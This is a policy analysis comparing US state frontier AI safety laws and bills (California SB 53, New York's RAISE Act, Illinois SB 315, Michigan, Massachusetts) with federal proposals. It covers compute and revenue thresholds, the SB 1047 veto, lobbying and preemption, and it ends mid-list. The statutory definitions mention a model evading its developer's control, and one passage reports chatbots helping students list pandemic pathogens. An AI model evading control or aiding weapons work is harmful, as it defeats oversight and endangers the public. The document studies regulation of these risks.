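# State Frontier AI Safety Laws as a Model for Other Jurisdictions: Comparison with California and Federal Bills

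## The laws and bills compared, and the terms they share

State frontier AI safety laws are American statutes that regulate the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent disasters, such as a biological attack planned with the help of an AI system. California enacted one in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage such dangers and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires them to hire outside auditors. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills pending, and Congress has not enacted a comparable law.

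California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws share one core template. Most of the definitions match almost word for word, so a reader who knows California's terms can follow the other two laws.

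### The shared vocabulary

*California SB 53* (2025), whose enacted text is reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and the capacity to adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so splitting training into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

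A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The legal thresholds are totals of these operations, however long the training lasts. The term causes confusion because engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the legal threshold as a rate.

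A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers. The accounting firm KPMG estimates in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that only a few companies meet both thresholds today, but that the number could rise quickly by 2030.

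Catastrophic risk is narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
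- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot encouraging one teenager to commit suicide and the gradual loss of jobs across an economy.

A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The three statutes use the term "frontier AI framework", while the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses "safety and security protocols". A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with its framework. The duty to comply gives the framework its legal force, because the state can penalize the company for breaking its commitments, most of which the company chooses itself.

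### Frontier laws and other AI laws

Counts of "state AI laws" are a poor guide to frontier AI regulation. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, according to CSIS, and have enacted three frontier laws. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan observe in *The new frontier*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that most of the AI bills of 2025 dealt with one or two particular harms.

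California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists its main duties, which require operators to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to publish protocols for dealing with self-harm. Injured people can sue under SB 243, but the RAISE Act, whose current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates no private right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state.

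Deepfake laws restrict what people may do with fabricated audio or video, for instance in an election campaign. Laws on automated decisions restrict how an employer, landlord or insurer may use software to judge people. Both kinds of law impose duties based on how a model is used, regardless of its size, whereas frontier laws apply based on how much computation went into training it. A start-up that runs a companion app on another company's model must therefore obey SB 243 but not SB 53, while a laboratory that has trained a frontier model and kept it for internal use must obey SB 53 but not SB 243.

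A count of AI bills can greatly overstate how many are frontier bills. In October 2025 a Massachusetts committee advanced five AI bills, which Senator Mike Moore described in *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). Only one, S 2630, was a frontier bill. Another would limit how employers use electronic monitoring when they hire, promote or discipline staff.

### How a state bill becomes law

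The basic process is the same everywhere. A legislator introduces a bill, a committee examines it, and the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats these steps. Once both have passed identical text, the governor signs or vetoes it. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 ended SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier bill.

A bill's text can change completely before it becomes law. Illinois's SB 315 was introduced in the Senate in January 2025 as an amendment to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, so the version labeled "as introduced" is about loans. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, a floor amendment later replaced the entire text with the AI act, and the Senate passed the result on May 21, 2026. The news site MeriTalk reported that the bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House and went to Governor JB Pritzker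 on June 26. He signed it on July 6.

In New York, after both houses pass a bill, the legislature must deliver it to the governor, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, according to the county association NYSAC (2026). Delivery can come months after passage, which leaves time to bargain. The governor may agree to sign on condition that the legislature later passes specified changes, called chapter amendments. After the governor signs the original bill, legislators introduce the changes as a separate bill, which must also pass both houses.

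New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, she and legislative leaders had already agreed to rewrite it. The amending bill, S 8828, followed in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the action history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

S 8828 repeals the whole article that the first RAISE Act bill created and replaces it with one much closer to California's law. It also moves the effective date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. Summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore often describe duties that no longer exist, and the December 2025 text is the wrong one for other jurisdictions to copy.

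### Where each law and bill stands

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Sponsors | Status | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Enacted | September 29, 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (S 6953-B / A 6453-B, amended by S 8828) | Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | Enacted, then amended | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
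| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Rep. Daniel Didech | Enacted | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner | In a House committee | – | – |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Joint committee, from a bill by Sen. Barry Finegold | In committee since October 2025; frontier rules now in a Senate economic development bill, S 3228, under negotiation with the House | – | – |

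Illinois's requirements start on different dates, though news reports tend to give only the first. From January 1, 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a disclosure statement on file naming its owners and contacts. The act sets no later date for the duties to report incidents and to publish a report with each new model, so they begin when it takes effect. The requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit begin on January 1, 2028.

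Throughout 2027, Illinois will require large developers' model reports to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, because California has required the same companies to publish frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

Michigan's bill looks unlikely to pass. Lightner introduced it on June 24, 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. LegiList's *HB 4668* lists its latest action as a transfer to the Committee on Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026. The CSIS survey judged that the bill was not close to approval. Michigan's two-year session closes at the end of December, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse.

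Massachusetts is harder to follow because most comparisons cite a bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), whose official history ends on October 16, 2025, when it went to the Senate's budget committee. The Senate later attached AI regulations to a separate $575.4 million economic development package, which it passed on July 24, 2026, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported in *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

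The House had passed its own version of the package 148–2 on July 8, without any frontier provisions. Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two texts since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the frontier rules are in Section 164 of the Senate text and that the talks were still going on December 3. Both chambers must pass a common version by January 5, 2027, or the package dies. July 31 used to be the cutoff for formal sessions in an election year, but new rules let legislators meet later to vote on negotiated bills, as Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*.

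S 2630, the earlier Massachusetts bill, resembled California's law and let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. The Senate's newer text would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators would test the models themselves, whereas Illinois's auditors check whether a company has followed its framework. Ryan (2026) writes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the proposal would set the strictest state safeguards in the country. A comparison based only on S 2630 therefore understates how strict the Massachusetts proposal now is, though the House has not agreed to any of these changes.

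### Federal proposals and preemption

Congress has had several proposals before it that bear on frontier developers or on the states' power to regulate them. None has become law.

- A ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation formed part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in 2025, until Congress dropped it.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers.
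- The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules.
- The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in September 2025, would suspend state AI laws for a period.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing scheme for advanced AI.
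- The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 ask Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws; they are a request to legislators and bind nobody.

Several of these involve preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident (a serious event listed in the statute), while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If Congress enacted a 15-day deadline, New York and Illinois could keep their shorter deadlines if it were a floor, but it would override them if it were a ceiling.

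States can also preempt local rules. California's law overrides local ordinances on the same subject passed after January 1, 2025, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

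## Why states legislated before Congress

Congress could set either a floor or a ceiling for state laws by passing its own frontier AI law, but it hasn't. Meanwhile, states have enacted hundreds of AI laws of all kinds. The counts below come from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page kept by MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients, and from a later edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

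| Period | AI bills introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | – |
| 2024 | 635, in 45 states | 99 |
| 2025 | 1,208, in 50 states | 145 |
| 2026, up to March | 1,561, in 45 states | – |

MultiState defines AI bills broadly, including those on facial recognition, self-driving cars and study committees. In March 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted just over 800 bills, about half of MultiState's total for the same month, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Counts of enacted laws agree more closely. Babwah Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to his *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

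Only two of the state AI laws enacted in 2025, California's and New York's, were full frontier laws. So the reasons states pass AI laws in general may not explain why a few of them regulate frontier models, and some of the usual explanations don't.

### The federal gap

Congress's inaction is the usual explanation for state frontier AI laws, but it does not explain why only three states have passed them, since every state had the same room to act. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) recounts that supporters of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, argued that California should put guardrails on AI if Congress would not. The paper calls SB 1047 the first state or federal bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models.

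President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, five months after California's legislature passed SB 1047, so the revocation cannot be the original cause of state legislation, though some accounts cite it. It matters more for later bills, because no federal reporting duty remained for a state law to duplicate when New York passed the RAISE Act and Wiener expanded SB 53 in mid-2025. CSIS also traces the 10^26 threshold in most state bills to the order.

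Federal hostility since then has probably discouraged some states. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Babwah Brennen says only that federal pressure "may have" caused the drop, and he finds no clear pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money a state stood to lose. His counts show that states kept passing AI laws, but they don't support the claim in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, that states were increasingly defying the president.

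### Voters, companies and ambitious politicians

Many people worry about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

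That concern explains the volume of AI legislation better than it explains frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and 28 on data centers, by Babwah Brennen's count. No state enacted a full frontier law in those months, although Illinois's was awaiting the governor's signature. Voters who object to a nearby data center, or to what a chatbot tells their child, aren't asking for a rule on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold came from the Biden order, and it reached California's legislature in a bill that AI safety groups sponsored.

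California went first because it has both the AI industry and a large market. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* adds that California produces 14.5% of American GDP, so developers can't easily give up its market. However, the companies a state can most easily regulate are also the ones whose jobs and taxes its governor wants to keep. New York and Illinois show that a state with a big market can legislate without having a cluster of AI laboratories.

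State politicians also had their own reasons to legislate. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe state legislators who saw a chance to set de facto national standards. Newsom could present state regulation as resistance to the president, as his office did in its press release for the expert report he had commissioned, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Party seems to matter more for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. By July 2026, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had passed some AI law that year, but all three frontier laws come from states that Democrats run. Three cases can't prove much, and a Republican is sponsoring Michigan's bill, though it has hardly moved.

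### What SB 1047 required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to costly modified versions of them. It required developers, before training began, to protect the model against theft, write a safety framework and be able to shut down the model and every copy under their control.

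The central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This was chiefly mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it except for training, testing and legal compliance. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would vouch for it in a signed statement.

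The bill also applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's computing. The attorney general could have sued for damages and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. The maximum would have risen to 30% for later violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the threshold.

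The bill's official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, both of which condemned the veto in statements published by Senator Scott Wiener. CSIS names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a vocal supporter. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Opponents objected to potential liability for harm done with their models. They also feared that the shutdown rule would hurt open-source development, because developers can't control copies of a model once they have published it. The final text partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Other critics thought the checks on cloud customers amounted to surveillance.

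### The reasons Newsom gave for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main complaint was that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on large models even for trivial tasks, whether or not they were deployed in high-risk settings. He wanted a law based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

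He disagreed with those who wanted no state law at all, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 fit poorly with what he did next. SB 53, which he signed a year later to the day, also selects models by training computation and ignores how they are used. It replaced the $100 million cost test with a revenue test that limits the heaviest duties to the richest companies. A dangerous model that is cheap and specialized falls outside SB 53, just as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. CSIS notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. This would have partly met Newsom's complaint, but legislators dropped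 it. Another state that used the veto message as a guide to what a governor will sign would probably fix the wrong things, because the changes that seem to have mattered were the removal of the release ban, the shutdown rule and the broad liability.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final report on June 17. The report sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and does not endorse any bill.

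The motto reflects the view that developers know far more about their models than any government does, so the state should have them publish what they know about risks and safeguards and should give others the means to check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbors for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. As a warning against trust without verification, they cite tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them to the public. The report states that it doesn't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

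Newsom had asked for evidence, and the report responded partly by broadening what counts as evidence. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, so if only observed harms counted, legislators would have to wait for an attack before acting to prevent one. Bommasani and colleagues argue that historical comparison, modeling and adversarial testing also count as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This is right, although historical comparison leaves analysts a lot of freedom in choosing which cases to compare.

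The report also included newer evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Both companies published these warnings voluntarily. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because the state would have known much less without these publications and no law obliged either company to continue them.

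SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules three weeks after the report appeared, and just over a week after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the rules as drawn from the report. They would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and risk evaluations and to report the worst incidents to the state. The rules largely turned promises that leading developers had already made into legal duties, so they required little new from the companies with the most lobbyists.

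The table compares the vetoed bill with the law that replaced it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
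| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Companies renting out computing clusters | Must identify and check customers | No duties |
| New state board | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 applies the "trust" part of "trust but verify" more fully than the "verify" part. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before final passage, according to CSIS. For verification, the law still has whistleblower protection and incident reports, which both depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem.

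### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying had a clearer effect on the text of these laws than campaign money did. CSIS attributes the removal of third-party evaluations from the RAISE Act to fierce opposition, and links industry resistance to the loss of release bans and shutdown rules across the states. As the bills became milder, some opponents began to support them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 even though it requires audits. OpenAI called the approach a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

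The campaign money arrived too late to explain why states acted. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push them. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards, with donors including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

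Assemblymember Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, became the test case when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June 2026.

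His defeat is hard to read as a verdict on frontier laws, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. It also didn't deter other states. Pritzker signed SB 315 within weeks, and the Massachusetts Senate passed its stricter rules later in July. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races in the general election, crypto and AI super PACs spent most of their money backing candidates who lost.

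### States as laboratories

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. CSIS applies this idea to frontier AI, where the strictest state bills, such as SB 1047, failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. CSIS sees Congress beginning to build on the states' work in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 whose frontier rules follow the same outline as the state laws.

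California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody learned whether its release ban or shutdown rule would have made AI safer or driven developers away. State legislation has so far produced evidence about which laws can pass, but very little about which laws work. Even the evidence about what can pass is less settled than it looked when only California and New York had acted, because Illinois's legislature has now approved mandatory audits by wide margins.

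The experiments aren't independent either. CSIS itself points out that the same companies, experts and advocacy groups worked on many of these texts, and suggests that later bills moved toward SB 53 because it had already passed. Three states with nearly the same law are repeating one experiment. Illinois's audits are the most useful variation in current law, because the same developers will face them there but not in the other two states.

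### Expertise, cost and national security

Critics of state action doubt that legislators know enough. The Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that state legislators have had little chance to identify market failures or weigh costs against benefits. This objection is weaker for California, which spent nine months on an expert report before passing SB 53. A disclosure law also requires less technical knowledge from legislators, because the developer writes the safety framework. The objection is stronger once the law is in operation, when officials must judge whether a company's account of its own testing is adequate. SB 53 does not create the specialist board that SB 1047 would have given California.

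*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents a technology trade association's argument that differences in state definitions, duties and enforcement raise compliance costs for companies that operate across state lines. This is plausible for chatbot or insurance rules, which cover thousands of firms and vary a lot. The argument is weaker for frontier laws, which share a template and place their heaviest duties on a handful of companies, and the announcement does not estimate what those laws cost. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

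Frazier and Thierer make a different complaint in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. Similar wording across the states doesn't answer this complaint and, if anything, strengthens it. OpenAI's phrase "reverse federalism" implies the same thing. Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories assumed that each experiment would stay within its state, but a frontier model is the same product in Texas as in California. Texans have no vote on SB 53 but live with its effects on the models. The best reply is that the dangers also cross state lines, so Texans gain too if SB 53 prevents a disaster, and that Congress, where Texas is represented, can override the law.

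One objection to state laws is that weapons and foreign cyberattacks are national security matters for the federal government to handle. Newsom rejected this objection in his message vetoing SB 1047, and the bill would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Still, the federal government has advantages that no state can match. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to keep non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

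Those testing agreements are voluntary, however, and so is the framework the White House adopted the same month for early government access to new models. A state law that makes a company publish its safety framework doesn't interfere with either. A state ban on releasing a model would be harder to defend on this ground, because it could block a model that the federal government had tested and wanted in use.

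## Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

A company's duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 depend first on how much computation it used to train its models, and then on its revenue. Each law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the company's safety framework must address. The three states chose the same thresholds and almost the same definition, but other legislators have chosen differently.

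| Law or bill | Models covered | Who bears the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Any developer of a covered model |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | More than $5 million in computing cost | Developers whose models cost more than $100 million in computing over 12 months; others have no duties |
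| California AB 1 (introduced December 2026) | 10^25 operations | Developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations for basic duties | Providers of models that reach 10^25 operations, or that the European AI Office designates |

AB 1 is a bill to toughen SB 53. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes its spending test in her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives its computation threshold in *RTFB* (2026).

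The three existing state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In effect, they cover every major frontier developer in the world.

### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before starting it. The usual rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

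Take a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters, trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer first trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10^26. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is over the threshold if the later training counts.

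California counts computation used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the computing threshold, according to the enacted text in AGORA. Illinois also counts material modifications to an earlier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's definition covers anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much computation, so a developer that plans all this training in advance is covered before it reaches the threshold.

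The clause leaves some room for argument about which computation counts. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, and the rest goes into updating its parameters. The natural reading of the statute includes both. If more than half of the 2 × 10^25 operations went into generating attempts, a developer that counted only the updates would have a total below 10^26.

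Calculating with a model's total number of parameters can also overstate its training compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its original training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold for the heaviest duties.

Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's definition has a similar effect because it depends on how much computation the company itself has used. Read literally, the definition would let a company use 9 × 10^25 operations to further train someone else's frontier model and stay outside the law, even though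 the model's total training computation would be nearly twice the threshold.

The text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used enough computation and cost more than $10 million. Developers had to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a company couldn't stay below $10 million by using its own cheap chips.

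### Cost tests

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act originally used the same two limits as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, before New York adopted California's test.

When a law sets both a compute limit and a cost limit, the effective threshold rises as computing gets cheaper, without legislators deciding to raise it. Limits of 10^26 operations and $100 million coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If the price halves, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and the law applies only above 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have raised the threshold further by adjusting the dollar amounts for inflation.

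Michigan's bill uses only spending to determine what it covers. If 10^18 operations cost one dollar, its $5 million test would cover models trained with at least 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of California's threshold. CSIS thinks the sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million, but was preceded by hundreds of experiments. The bill's second test, $100 million in spending over a year, may be an attempt to include the cost of such experiments.

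This approach has the advantage of covering a big developer's small models as well as its largest one. But it would not cover a company whose only model cost $50 million, and it might not cover DeepSeek, because it is unclear whether a failed experiment is a "model" whose cost counts toward the $100 million.

To cover small but powerful models, New York's original RAISE Act included distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if the computation cost at least $5 million. The amended law dropped this provision. CSIS points out that once engineers found another way to make small models powerful, the provision would not have covered those models.

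### The revenue test

Revenue determines how much a frontier developer must do. SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to write a safety framework, but they must still publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. CSIS is therefore mistaken in describing the law as covering only companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

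Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The revenue test counts income from all sources, including a parent company's, so a retailer's AI subsidiary could qualify as a large frontier developer. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing does not qualify, however dangerous its model is. It might also publish nothing, because developers owe a transparency report only when they make a model available to others.

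Fast-growing companies also get a delay, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Revenue is simple to check, and a revenue test spares young companies the cost of compliance. But the second argument is weak for companies that already exceed the computation threshold. SB 1047 treated $100 million as a plausible price for a run of 10^26 operations, and a company that can pay that much can afford to write a safety framework. The argument will get stronger if computing becomes much cheaper.

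AB 1's research-spending test would cover well-funded newcomers, because laboratories spend money on research long before they earn any. A federal bill uses a similar measure. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor describing coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments".

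A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other measures, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. Headcount looks like the worst of these, because a small laboratory can hand much of its research to AI agents. Spending is the best, though it is harder to verify than revenue. Companies would have to separate spending on frontier research from spending on other engineering, and a state that adopted the test would need accounting rules to stop them from classifying expenses in their own favor.

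### Which harms count

In all three state laws, the threshold of more than 50 casualties includes serious injuries, though some summaries, including CSIS's, mention only deaths. Property can be intangible, so stolen digital assets could count toward the $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and information that is publicly available elsewhere in "a substantially similar form".

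The exclusion for public information could cause disputes about biological weapons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialized training make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had four candidate pathogens and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A developer could argue that all of this information was already public. The state could reply that nobody had published it together as a plan. That is the better reading of "form", because much of an expert's work is putting scattered facts together.

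Other bills set the level differently:

- SB 1047 covered mass casualties, without giving a number, and damage of at least $500 million.
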